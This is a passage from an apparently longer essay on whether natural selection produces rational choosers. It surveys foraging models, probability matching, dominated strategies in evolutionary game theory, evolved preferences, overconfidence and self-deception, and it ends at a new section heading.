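Economists test whether an animal is rational by checking whether its choices are consistent. Biologists have built models in which an animal does as well as it possibly can and still violates two consistency conditions, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. These models contradict a common assumption among biologists who study animal decisions. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) describes the assumption, which is that animals that get as much fitness as they can should choose as if they were following one ranking, because fitness is a single number.

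### When today's options predict tomorrow's

John McNamara, Peter Trimmer and Alasdair Houston published one such model in 2014. Their forager can't take another food item while it is handling one. Items appear and disappear whether or not it eats them, and it makes the choices that maximise its long-run rate of energy gain.

Huneman and Martens give a simplified version with three foods. A provides 20 units of energy and takes 20 units of time, B provides 8 and takes 5, and C provides 18 and takes 10. A and C are always gone after the first unit of time. B stays if it is there at the start, and a food that is missing at the start never appears later. The forager's best choices over 20 units of time are as follows.

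| Foods present | Best first choice | Energy gained | Best total from any other start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | 32 (B four times) | 20 (A) |
| B and C | C | 34 (C, then B twice) | 32 (B four times) |
| A and C | A | 20 (A) | 18 (C, then nothing) |
| A, B and C | C | 34 (C, then B twice) | 32 (B four times) |

When offered two options at a time, the forager picks A over C, C over B, and B over A, a cycle. It also switches from A to C when B is added to the choice between them, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. C is a rich, quick meal, but it is better than A only if there will be food afterwards, and B's presence now means that there will be.

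The preference between A and C reverses only if B's presence now makes it more likely to be present later. Let $q$ be the chance that B is there for the last ten units of time. Starting with C then yields $18 + 16q$ on average, against 20 from A, so C is better when $q$ is above one in eight. The forager therefore switches from A to C only if $q is below one in eight when B is absent now and above one in eight when B is present.

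*Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the University of Bristol's announcement of the model, compares the forager with a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. Houses take different amounts of time to renovate, so which of two houses she should buy can depend on a third that she doesn't buy now.

A trader could not use this cycle as a money pump. Suppose the forager is about to get C and then nothing, worth 18 units of energy. It would give up to 2 units to have A instead, up to 12 more to exchange A for four Bs, and up to 2 more to exchange those for C followed by two Bs. It would then have given up at most 16 units, and the food it gets would have risen from 18 units to 34. To start the cycle again, the trader would have to take away the two later Bs, and the forager would want 16 units for them.

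Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, had already derived intransitive choices in another way. In their model, an option that the animal doesn't take now can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck later. An invented example has the same mechanism. An animal must find 3 units of food within two days or it starves. It can try one source a day, and the same two sources are there on both days. Picking berries yields 1 unit nine times in ten and 2 units otherwise. Fishing yields 2 units with probability 0.7, and looking for a carcass yields 3 units with probability 0.3. Otherwise they yield nothing. If the animal makes the best choice on the second day, its chances of survival are these:

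- With berries and fish, 73% if it starts with berries and 70% if it starts with fish.
- With fish and a carcass, 58% if it starts with fish and 51% if it starts with the carcass.
- With a carcass and berries, 51% if it starts with the carcass and 37% if it starts with berries.

So it picks berries over fish, fish over the carcass, and the carcass over berries. In the second case, fishing is the better start because after a bad first day the animal can still look for a carcass. Fishing on both days succeeds 49% of the time, less than the 51% from starting with the carcass, but the option to switch adds another 9 percentage points. In the first case, one failed day of fishing is fatal, because neither berries nor fish can yield 3 units in a day.

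The animal is equally hungry at the start of all three cases, but the amount of food it still needs changes overnight, and that change causes the result. According to the University of Bristol, earlier work on intransitive choice relied on such changes in the animal's state, and the 2014 model is more general because it does not.

### Risk that strikes a whole population

In both models, each animal's risks are independent of the others'. When a risk such as drought or flood affects the whole population at once, selection can favour animals that choose at random.

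Suppose years are dry with probability 0.7 and wet otherwise, and each animal lives for one year and must pick a nest site before it knows which kind of year it will be. Nesting on low ground gives 3 offspring in dry years and none in wet ones, and nesting on high ground does the reverse. An animal that nests low averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 offspring, and one that nests high averages 0.9. But a type that always nests low dies out in the first wet year, so its chance of lasting ten years is $0.7^{10}$, or under 3%. Each founder still has an average of $2.1^{10} \approx 1{,}668$ descendants after ten years, but only because it has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ if all ten years are dry.

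Now take a large type whose members each nest low with probability 0.7 and high with probability 0.3. It multiplies by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 in dry years and by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 in wet ones. Its geometric mean growth, which decides its long-run size, is

$$2.1^{0.7} \times 0.9^{0.3} \approx 1.63.$$

If a share $f$ of a type nests low, the type grows by a factor of $(3f)^{0.7}\,(3(1-f))^{0.3}$ a year. This factor is 1.5 for a type that splits evenly and about 1.40 for one in which 90% nest low. It is greatest when $f$ equals 0.7, the probability of a dry year.

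Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, derive this result for a general choice between two actions. They also simulated a case with sun 75% of the time. A type that always made the choice suited to sun grew from 10 individuals to almost 16 million in 13 generations, and had none left in the next. The type that chose in proportion 75 to 25 reached 174 million after 25 generations. (The simulated types evidently had different weather from one another, so these figures illustrate their fates but are not the results of a race.)

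Brennan and Lo offer the model as an explanation of probability matching, a habit that experimenters have reported in people and in animals from ants to primates. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always guesses heads will be right 70% of the time. People tend instead to guess heads on about 70% of tosses, which makes them right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

An agent with one fixed scale of value would always nest on the site with the higher score. If the two sites scored the same, it might alternate between them, but it would have no reason to prefer one ratio to another, and in the model only one ratio gives the fastest growth.

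The exact match depends on animals on the wrong site having no offspring. If they have 1 each, the best split is 90 to 10. If they have 1.3 or more, the type that always nests low grows fastest, and selection favours consistent choice again. The animals in the basic model also cannot predict the weather. A type that could predict it would triple every year, and would outgrow the 70–30 type even if foresight reduced its offspring by 45%. Brennan and Lo define intelligence as any link of this sort between what an individual does and its reproductive success, and they suggest that selection keeps it limited because of its drawbacks.

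Nor does the result hold if each animal's risk is independent. Suppose each nest has its own 70% chance of suiting low ground, as when the danger is a predator that finds some nests and misses others. In a large type that always nests low, about 70% of nests then succeed every year, so no single year can wipe it out. A type that nests low with probability $f$ multiplies each year by

$$2.1f + 0.9(1-f) = 0.9 + 1.2f,$$

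which is greatest when $f = 1$. The type that always nests low now really does grow by a factor of 2.1, while the 70–30 type manages only 1.74. The odds that each animal faces are the same as before, but the opposite type wins.

### Investors who fail together

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) applies this idea to competition between firms and investors. Kuhle illustrates it with two ferries, one well maintained and the other leaking. Rational travellers all board the well-maintained ferry, while irrational travellers may board either. If the well-maintained ferry happens to sink and the leaking one stays afloat, all the rational travellers drown and some irrational ones survive.

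In his basic model, firms choose one of two technologies in each period. The first is better with probability $P > 1/2$, and every firm that chose the worse technology goes out of business. Rational firms always choose the first, so the chance that any of them remain after $t$ periods is $P^t$, which shrinks towards zero. A type that chooses at random always has some members that chose the better technology.

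"Always" is true only because Kuhle assumes infinitely many firms. No new firms enter his basic model, so every type shrinks. If $P$ is 0.7, a type that splits 70 to 30 loses nearly half its members in a typical period, and a million such firms would be down to about one after 23 periods. Rational firms have only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of lasting that long, but eventually both kinds die out. Random choice lets a type survive indefinitely only if the survivors multiply, as the animals do in Brennan and Lo's model.

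In Kuhle's second model, investors can spread their money over any number of assets. Each asset's return is the market's return plus a random part of its own, and an investor whose return falls below a minimum has to leave. Holding a little of everything cancels out the random parts and gives the best chance of staying in, so all rational investors hold the same portfolio. Irrational investors put all their money into one asset picked at random.

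Suppose the market returns 5% a year on average with a standard deviation of 15 points, each asset's return also has a random part of its own with a standard deviation of 30 points, and an investor has to leave if she loses more than 20% in a year. A diversified investor leaves in about 5% of years, and an investor with a single asset in about 23%. But if the market falls by 30%, every diversified investor has to leave, while about 37% of single-asset investors remain because their asset did well enough.

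With these invented numbers, a fall bad enough to remove the diversified investors happens about once every 21 years. After 20 years without one, all of them would remain, but only about 1% of the investors who held a single asset would. For most of that time, an observer would see what the selection argument predicts. The result also depends on the rule that removes an investor after one bad year. Without that rule, an investor who hasn't borrowed still has 70% of her money after a 30% fall.

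Brennan and Lo call behaviour like placing 30% of nests on high ground a primitive kind of altruism, because it is worse for the individual but helps the population survive. Kuhle points out that in his model an irrational choice doesn't improve anyone else's chances, and he seems to be right. An animal that nests on high ground doesn't help its neighbours on low ground, who die in a wet year wherever it nests.

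Kuhle also suggests that false beliefs could produce the random choices. Suppose each person lives for one period and has one child if she chose the right technology. In a type that splits 70 to 30, 70% of children believe that the first technology is more likely to win, and 30% believe the opposite although they know the same history. Selection would then preserve disagreement, with a minority always wrong about the odds. But people who all knew the odds and chose with a weighted coin would do equally well. Selection favours the variety of choices here, and false beliefs are only one way to produce it.

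### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

An agent can also guard against shared risks by choosing cautiously every time. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* (Price and Jones, 2020) describes herders in the arid north of Kenya who can keep goats or camels. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, even allowing for deaths in drought years, but the herders prefer a mixture, and above a certain level of wealth they greatly increase the share of camels. A household with mostly camels has almost a 70% chance of lasting in the long term, compared with 0.4% for one with only goats.

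Price and Jones argue that selection for fitness in a varying environment leads to pessimistic probability weighting, in which bad outcomes count for more than their probability. The economic theory that they use ranks outcomes from best to worst. If $\theta_i$ is the probability of getting something at least as good as outcome $i$, that outcome receives the weight

$$w(\theta_i) - w(\theta_{i-1}),$$

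where $\theta_0 = 0$ and $w$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Ordinary expected utility is the case $w(\theta) = \theta$. An agent is pessimistic if $w(\theta) \le \theta$.

Huneman and Martens use an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha to show how weighting outcomes differently from their probabilities can improve decisions. A forager can take 5 units of energy for sure, or a gamble that gives 9 or 1 with equal probability. If each unit becomes one offspring, both options average 5. But if the weather settles the gamble for everyone at once, a type that gambles has a geometric mean growth of only $\sqrt{9 \times 1} = 3$. An animal that gives the good outcome a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5 values the gamble at 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3, so it correctly turns the gamble down.

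Weights like these break an axiom of expected utility called independence, which implies that an agent who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of winning nothing. They can also produce the choices in Arbital's version of the Allais paradox. For example, a woman might have $w(\theta) = \theta/(3 - 2\theta)$, which gives a probability of 0.5 the same weight of 0.25, and value $5 million 1.2 times as much as $1 million. If a certain $1 million is worth 1 to her, a 90% chance of $5 million is worth 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, so she takes the certain million. But she values a 9% chance of $5 million at about 0.038 and a 10% chance of $1 million at about 0.036, so she prefers the chance at the larger prize. She would lose money at Arbital's switch, even though her weighting protects her from shared risks.

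Price and Jones's result depends on the assumption that the agent's scale of value only translates consumption into survival and fertility. The scale can't adjust for variation between years, so the weights have to. If selection could reshape the scale itself, it might produce the same caution without violating any axiom.

### Describing the choices more fully

Huneman and Martens answer the 2014 foraging model with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. He then offers you cocaine as an alternative, and you decide to stay at home. The third option has reversed your choice between the first two, but nobody would call you inconsistent. You have learned something about your host, so having tea with him is now a different outcome from the one you had accepted.

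In the same way, C followed by nothing and C followed by two Bs are different outcomes. The forager ranks whole futures, worth 34, 32, 20 and 18 units, and always picks the best one available. The animal looking for berries, fish or a carcass also picks the plan with the better chance of survival from each pair. If we describe the options this way, neither animal violates any axiom.

We can test this reply, so it does more than relabel the options. An experimenter could put out all three foods and always remove B before the forager finishes C. If the forager had chosen C for the sake of the later meals, it should return to A once it has learned that B will be removed. But it might never learn. A forager that keeps taking B over A when B is available only once gets 8 units instead of 20. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*,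 discuss such bad decisions as possible side effects of rules that perform well overall.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* notes that the value of an option depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option itself. This is clear in a model but causes considerable difficulties in experiments, because the state is inside the animal.

When a risk is shared, the usual way to reconcile selection with expected utility is to measure value by the logarithm of the number of offspring. The average of the logarithms of a type's yearly growth is the logarithm of its geometric mean growth. An animal that maximises the average logarithm of its offspring therefore maximises long-run growth, and it also satisfies every axiom of expected utility. It turns down the gamble on 9 or 1 because the average logarithm is 1.10 for the gamble and 1.61 for the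 certain 5.

The repair fails when an animal faces shared and individual risks together. Suppose one gamble depends on the weather and another on each animal's own luck with predators, and both give 9 or 1 with equal probability. Any scale that considers only an animal's own number of offspring must rate the two gambles the same, but a type that takes the first grows by a factor of 3 per generation, and a type that takes the second grows by 5. Huneman and Martens give the correct measure as

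$$\sum_s f(s)\,\log\Bigl(\sum_x x\,p(x \mid s)\Bigr),$$

where $f(s)$ is the probability of the shared state $s$, such as a drought, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the individual's chance of $x$ offspring in that state. Individual luck is averaged before taking the logarithm and shared luck afterwards, so the two affect the result differently even when they give an animal the same odds. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, concluded that evolution has a stronger link to the alternatives to expected utility theory than to that theory itself.

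Some biologists and economists have tried to restore the link between selection and rational choice by measuring an animal's offspring relative to the population average. The gamble on the weather scores the same as the certain option when hardly any animals gamble. When half the population gambles, the gamble scores 0.81 and the certain option 1.19. An animal choosing by this measure would have to know how common the gamble is, and Okasha thought it very unlikely that animals could adjust their behaviour to that. An animal that simply inherited a greater fear of droughts than of predators would not need to know this, but it would treat two gambles differently even though they offered it the same odds.

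Huneman and Martens agree with Okasha, and infer that we should not assume these individuals maximise fitness at all. If they don't, the fact that they break the axioms is no evidence that fitness and consistency conflict. This may preserve the link between fitness and consistency, but it doesn't support step 5, since the survivors still break the axioms.

The nesting animals need a different repair, because a single animal is more likely to have 3 offspring on low ground, and no rescaling of its own offspring count makes high ground better. The 70–30 split is best only for the type, so one could treat the type as the agent and say that it chooses its proportions rationally. But according to Wilson's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha thinks that treating evolved organisms as agents is often justified, while treating natural selection itself as an agent often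 leads to confusion. Step 5 was also about the reasoning of the animals, firms or people that survive, and being part of a successful mixture does not mean that the animal on high ground has reasoned well.

With redescription, step 5 therefore holds for the foragers and for some choices under shared risk, but only in the economist's sense of rationality. Even then, step 5 predicts little by itself. An observer who knows only that the forager's ancestors survived selection can't tell whether it will take A or C. The observer also needs to know whether B will still be there later, and can then work out the choice from the energy and handling times without the axioms.

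## Game models in which irrational strategies win

The animals in the foraging and nesting models mostly chose between options that did not respond to them. In a game, each player's payoff depends on what other players do. Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when players with higher payoffs have more offspring or attract more imitators. Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, presented the theory as an answer to when it is reasonable to assume that people are rational.

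One of its basic results supports the selection argument. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so cooperation is a strictly dominated strategy. Let $x_C$ and $x_D$ be the shares of cooperators and defectors in a large population that pairs up at random, and $F_C$ and $F_D$ their average payoffs. Under replicator dynamics,

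$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_D}{x_C} = F_D - F_C = (1 + 4x_C) - 3x_C = 1 + x_C.$$

The right-hand side is never below 1, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows at least as fast as $e^t$, and the cooperators die out.

The same proof works whenever one strategy strictly dominates another. Ethan Akin published the result for replicator dynamics in 1980, and *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games* (Samuelson and Zhang, 1992) extended it to a broad class of models in which people imitate each other and strategies with higher payoffs grow by a larger percentage. Avoiding strictly dominated strategies is about the least that game theorists ask of a rational player, and in these models selection is enough to produce it. The survivors can still end up worse off than the players they replaced, as when defectors who get 1 each replace a population of cooperators who got 3 each.

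Selection is less reliable at eliminating a strategy that is worse only than a random mixture of others. Suppose dry and wet years alternate. Nesting on low ground gives 9 offspring in dry years and 1 in wet ones, high ground gives the reverse, and a slope between them gives 4 every year. An animal that tossed a coin between low and high ground would expect 5 offspring in either kind of year, so the coin toss strictly dominates the slope. But if every animal nests where its parent did, the low-ground and high-ground lines each multiply by only $\sqrt{9 \times 1} = 3$ a year in the long run, while the slope line multiplies by 4 and takes over.

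*Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) gives the condition that prevents dominated strategies from surviving. Roughly, each extra unit of payoff must add at least as much to growth as the unit before it. Models with separate generations often fail this condition because growth in them depends on the logarithm of payoff, so each extra unit adds less (Viossat, 2011, *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*). A type that inherited the coin toss itself would multiply by 5 a year and displace the animals on the slope, but selection cannot favour that type until it appears.

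### How dominated strategies survive

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, showed that even a strategy strictly dominated by one other strategy can survive forever under many plausible rules for how people change strategies. Their simplest example starts from a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gains 1, the loser loses 2, and a tie gives 0. Each person occasionally picks a strategy at random from the full list and switches to it with a probability proportional to how much better it is doing than her current one. The population never settles down. When rock is common, people move to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock.

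Now add a fourth strategy, a twin of scissors that always gets the same payoff. People switch to scissors and to the twin equally often, and the users of each leave at the same rate per head. If $x_S$ and $x_T$ are their shares and $\rho$ is the rate of leaving, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x_S - x_T) = -\rho\,(x_S - x_T),$$

so the two shares become equal. Finally, reduce the twin's payoff by a small amount $d$. Scissors now strictly dominates the twin, but such a small change hardly alters how people move between strategies, and the twin keeps nearly half of the people who would otherwise have played scissors.

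The twin, which always earns $d$ less than scissors, survives because people compare it with their current strategy. Someone losing with paper sees that the twin is doing much better and may switch to it without comparing it with scissors. People who already play the twin gain only $d$ by moving to scissors, so they move slowly. As long as the population keeps cycling, new users replace them. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's calculations, where a win is worth 1, at least 10% of the population repeatedly played the twin when $d$ was as high as 0.31, and at least 1% did when it was 0.66.

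Hofbauer and Sandholm's general theorem covers any rule of change that meets four conditions. Small changes in payoffs or shares must change the population's movement only slightly. Strategies with higher payoffs must tend to grow. The population may come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could gain by switching alone. If the best strategy is one that nobody uses, some people must take it up. To cover all such rules with a single game, they designed one whose payoffs push the population away from the centre and back from the edges, so that it circles forever in a ring between the two. They then added a slightly worse twin, as before.

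The theorem does not apply to replicator dynamics, because under replicator dynamics a strategy that nobody uses can never spread. But a small departure is enough for the dominated twin to survive, as it did when Hofbauer and Sandholm gave imitation a weight of 90% and choice from the full list of strategies a weight of 10%.

The dominated strategy disappears if the population settles down, because payoffs stop changing and people have time to find the better option. It also disappears if people always switch to the best strategy available. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people who notice a strategy is dominated would do well to stop playing it, but they doubt that people in large, complicated games always notice. A defender of the selection argument can't just assume that they do, since selection was supposed to produce good choosers from agents who weren't already good choosers.

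Imitation alone may not eliminate a dominated strategy either. In the standard model, a person looks at one other player chosen at random, so her chance of considering a strategy equals its share of the population. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) points out that people may look at several others, which can give rare strategies an advantage. For example, suppose a person looks at three others, lists the strategies she sees, and picks one from the list at random. If 10% of the population uses a strategy, she has a 13.6% chance of considering it. If she then adopts it with a probability proportional to its payoff, a strategy that always pays 10% less than its only rival settles at about 39% of the population. It dies out only if it pays at least a third less.

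People in that example sometimes switch to a worse strategy because they don't compare the new payoff with their own. Mertikopoulos and Viossat's main result is that dominated strategies can survive even when people do compare payoffs, though only in populations where the mix of strategies keeps changing. An advantage for common strategies, such as a tendency to conform, can also let dominated strategies survive.

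Replicator dynamics began as a model of biological inheritance, and theorists later reinterpreted it as a model of imitation. Animals inherit their strategies and don't choose them by sampling what others do, so the result that strictly dominated strategies die out is more secure for genes than for practices that people copy.

### Meeting one's own kind

The proof that cooperators die out assumes that both types face the same mixture of opponents. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, studied what happens when they don't. Suppose a share $r$ of each type's meetings is with its own type, and the rest are random. A few cooperators in a population of defectors meet each other in a share $r$ of their games and get 3, and they get nothing in the rest. Defectors there get 1. The cooperators can therefore invade if

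$$3r > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A few defectors in a population of cooperators get 1 when they meet each other and 5 otherwise, while the cooperators get 3. The defectors fail to invade if

$$r + 5(1-r) < 3, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Between these values each type can invade the other, and the population settles on a mixture. At $r = 0.4$, a third of the population cooperates.

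In nature, players often meet their own type, because relatives share traits and offspring tend to stay near their parents. Cooperating is still strictly dominated, since a cooperator would get more in every game by defecting.

Philosophers disagree about whether this makes cooperating irrational. According to causal decision theory, a player should consider only what her act would bring about. Defecting would not change her partner's strategy, so she should defect. According to evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*, she should ask how well things are likely to go given that she performs the act. Cooperators usually meet cooperators, so her cooperating is evidence that her partner will cooperate. If $r$ is 0.6 and the rest of the population cooperates, she can expect 3 if she cooperates and 2.6 if she defects. Skyrms argued that Jeffrey's framework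 is the right one for calculating fitness when meetings are not random.

But this doesn't show that it is the right one for making decisions. A lineage of cooperators does well because its members meet each other, but no member can change whom she meets by deciding what to do. A causal decision theorist can accept every calculation above and conclude that selection has favoured people who choose badly.

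Another way to defend the cooperators is to change what they want. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews models in which individuals inherit preferences and choose their strategies accordingly. Let $w(x,y)$ be the fitness from playing $x$ against $y$. She and Jörgen Weibull found that when players cannot observe each other's preferences, selection favours an agent that maximises

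$$(1-\kappa)\,w(x,y) + \kappa\,w(x,x), \qquad \text{with } \kappa = r.$$

The second term is what the agent would get if the other player acted as it does, and Alger compares it to Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted this way. In the prisoner's dilemma, this agent scores cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and defecting at $5 - 4\kappa$, so it prefers to cooperate when $\kappa$ is above 1/2. Against a defector, it scores cooperating at $3\kappa$ and defecting at 1, so it prefers to cooperate when $\kappa$ is above 1/3. These thresholds are the same as before. Judged by its own values, this agent never chooses a dominated strategy, so it is rational in the economist's sense, though it doesn't maximise its own fitness in each game.

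### Threats and promises

A disposition can also benefit those who have it by changing how others treat them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people in a dispute can gain by giving up their freedom to back down. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the person who made it, unless something will force her to do so.

Robert Frank, another economist, proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can supply this force. In one of his examples, a man whose $200 briefcase is stolen can get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. An owner who cares only about money will let the theft go, and a thief who knows this will steal the briefcase. If thieves know that an owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway, they may leave him alone, and he never has to go.

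This works only if thieves can recognise his temper. Suppose they recognise it with probability $q$ and otherwise steal. The vengeful owner then loses an average of $300(1-q)$ dollars per attempt, while the calm owner loses 200 dollars every time. The vengeful owner therefore loses less on average if $q$ is above 1/3. If thieves can't recognise his temper at all, he loses 100 dollars more per theft than the calm owner.

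Similarly, someone who would feel too guilty to break a promise can get partners that a known cheat cannot, although she also passes up chances to profit from cheating them.

A calm owner who could look vengeful would do better than either, because he would deter the same thieves without ever going to court. If such impostors became common, thieves would start to ignore angry looks, and real anger would no longer deter them either. Frank answered that the signs of emotion, such as blushing, are hard to fake. These signs can be imperfect, as long as others can tell real emotion from imitation often enough.

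### Which preferences evolve

Alger gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort $x$ and the other $y$, the first gets fitness

$$w(x,y) = \left(10 - \tfrac{y}{2}\right)x - x^2,$$

so each person's fishing makes the other's less productive. Each knows what the other wants, and their efforts settle at a Nash equilibrium. If both care only about their own fitness, each puts in an effort of 4 and gets 16.

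Suppose a newcomer is spiteful, and subtracts half of the other person's fitness from her own when she decides how much to fish. She chooses an effort of 4.52. He knows she will, so he reduces his effort to 3.87. Her fitness is then about 16.02 and his is 14.98. The first spiteful people therefore do better than everyone else, and spite spreads.

She still fishes more than is best for her own fitness. Her best response to his effort of 3.87 would be 4.03, which would give her 16.26. But he held back only because he knew that she would overfish. If he had known that she cared only about her own fitness, he would have put in 4, and both would have got 16.

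If only the weight a person gives to the other's fitness can evolve, the stable weight in this game is minus one fifth. Everyone then gets about 15.6, less than before spite appeared. When people's efforts help each other, as they arguably do in hunting whales, the same reasoning favours some altruism. People gain more from working hard when they know their partner will too.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that, in almost every game of the kind they studied, a player benefits from some tendency to depart from maximising their own payoff, because of how opponents respond to it. However, Alger's review shows that neither spite nor altruism has this advantage if one player's effort doesn't change how much the other gains from extra effort.

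Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, also in 2007, allowed any preferences to evolve in games with a finite number of actions. They found that if players can see each other's preferences, a stable population must get the highest fitness its members could reach together. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone must therefore cooperate. A population of defectors would not be stable, because newcomers could defect against the residents and cooperate with one another.

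This seems to conflict with the fishing example, where spite leaves everyone worse off. The results differ because newcomers at the lake could vary only in how spiteful or altruistic they were, while those in the model of Dekel and colleagues could also treat their own kind differently. Nobody knows which preferences mutation or culture can produce, and Alger notes that the modeller has to assume an answer. So these models give stronger evidence that selection can favour something other than fitness-maximising preferences than they give about what it would favour instead.

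Most of these effects disappear when players can't observe each other's preferences. If individuals then meet at random in a large population, a spiteful person overfishes but nobody holds back in response. Dekel and colleagues found that a stable outcome under these conditions must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which payoffs are fitness, and several researchers have proved that preferences for maximising one's own fitness resist invasion. This can fail in small populations, because even one newcomer may lead the residents to change what they do. However, Heifetz and colleagues showed that payoff-maximisers need not take over even when players observe preferences imperfectly.

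Alger suggests that the models with visible preferences suit families, whose members can watch each other for years. They fit anonymous trade much less well, and the selection argument is stronger there.

### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

A defender of the selection argument can reply that it can be rational to adopt a disposition like vengefulness. An owner who could choose his temper, and knew that thieves would see it, would choose to be vengeful. The philosopher David Gauthier went further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with people who share the disposition, and that acts which express a rational disposition are also rational. If he is right, it is not a mistake to cooperate with a trustworthy partner, even when cheating would gain more.

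Derek Parfit had already argued against this step in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence what he does, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Parfit concluded that taking the drug was rational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

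Parfit's distinction fits selection well, because selection acts on a disposition's total effect. The vengeful owner gains from every theft his temper prevents and loses from every day in court. If the gains exceed the losses, the disposition spreads, even though it leads owners to spend $300 recovering a $200 briefcase. On Parfit's view, step 5 is then true of the survivors' dispositions but false of some of their acts.

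Gauthier's view would make those acts rational too, at least for dispositions to cooperate. But even then, the owner in an evolutionary model inherited his temper rather than choosing it for a reason, and he would have gone to court just as angrily if no thief could have read it in his face.

### Overconfidence in contests

The vengeful owner's strategy works even if he knows exactly how much the day in court will cost him. But in a model that Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published in 2011, individuals gain by being wrong about themselves. Two individuals can each claim a resource such as food. As National Geographic described the rules, if both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one gets the resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. Individuals claim when they think they are stronger than their rival, but they can misjudge the rival's strength.

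An overconfident individual gets into some fights that it loses, but it also gets some resources without fighting, because rivals sometimes back down when they didn't need to. One of the researchers told Discover that, on balance, overconfidence makes sense whenever the value of the resource exceeds the harm from the conflict. Johnson and Fowler found that populations with accurate self-assessment were stable only under limited conditions.

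With a prize of 10 and a cost of 4, it is easy to see why. Suppose the rival claims half the time. Even someone who is certain to lose every fight gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 3$$

on average by claiming, and nothing by staying out. A rule of claiming only when one is stronger wastes such opportunities, and overconfidence partly makes up for the waste. The free prizes become rarer as overconfidence spreads. But even if every rival fights, claiming still pays for anyone with more than a 40% chance of winning, and a player who fights only when she thinks she is stronger would stay out when her chance is 45%.

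The main criticism is that this calculation favours claiming, whether or not the player holds a false belief. A player who knew she was weaker could do the same arithmetic and claim anyway. The model rules this out by making claims depend on who seems stronger, so a false belief can correct a poor decision rule, as in some cases of error management. If players could weigh the prize against the harm from a fight, those with accurate beliefs could claim as often as the overconfident ones when claiming was worthwhile, and avoid fights that were not worth the risk.

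Winning prizes without a fight also depends on having a rival who can be scared off. Johnson and Fowler limited their conclusion to small-scale conflict, and Discover's *Overestimating Your Own Abilities May Be an Evolutionary Boost* reports that they did not expect the same benefit in large, complex societies. Overconfident investors who trade too much, for example, have no rival who will back down and leave them the profit.

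### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

A false belief about oneself would be more directly useful if other people could detect bluffing. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that selection might favour self-deception because it makes people better at deceiving others. A liar may look nervous, or pause too long while keeping the story straight, but someone who believes the falsehood has no lie to hide. Trivers developed the theory with the psychologist William von Hippel in 2011. Unlike Johnson and Fowler's model, the theory explains why the false *belief* matters and not only the bold behaviour, since knowing the truth would give the liar away.

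The most serious objection is that people are bad at detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed many experiments in 2006 and found that listeners believed about 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. So even if self-deception makes a person look exactly as honest as someone telling the truth, it increases her chance of being believed by only about 8 percentage points. If convincing the listener is worth 100 units to her, she gains 8 units on average, and self-deception benefits her only if the false belief does less harm than that across all the decisions she bases on it. A man who wrongly convinces himself that he is a strong fighter may impress his neighbours, but he may also start a fight and lose it.

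Von Hippel and Trivers replied that the experiments underestimate how well people detect lies in ordinary life. In most of them, the listeners were strangers who couldn't ask questions, and the liars had little to lose. In a small community, people know each other's habits, can check a story later, and may punish a liar severely. This is a reasonable point, but checking also makes self-deception less useful, because neighbours who can check a story will find out that it is false whether or not the speaker believes it. Self-deception therefore helps most with claims that listeners can judge only by the speaker's manner, such as claims about what she feels or intends.

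Von Hippel and Trivers also suggested that a self-deceiver may still hold the truth unconsciously. This would reduce the harm, because she could still use the truth when a decision became dangerous. But then, like Caplan's soldiers, she would not be entirely mistaken.

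## Models of competition among firms and traders

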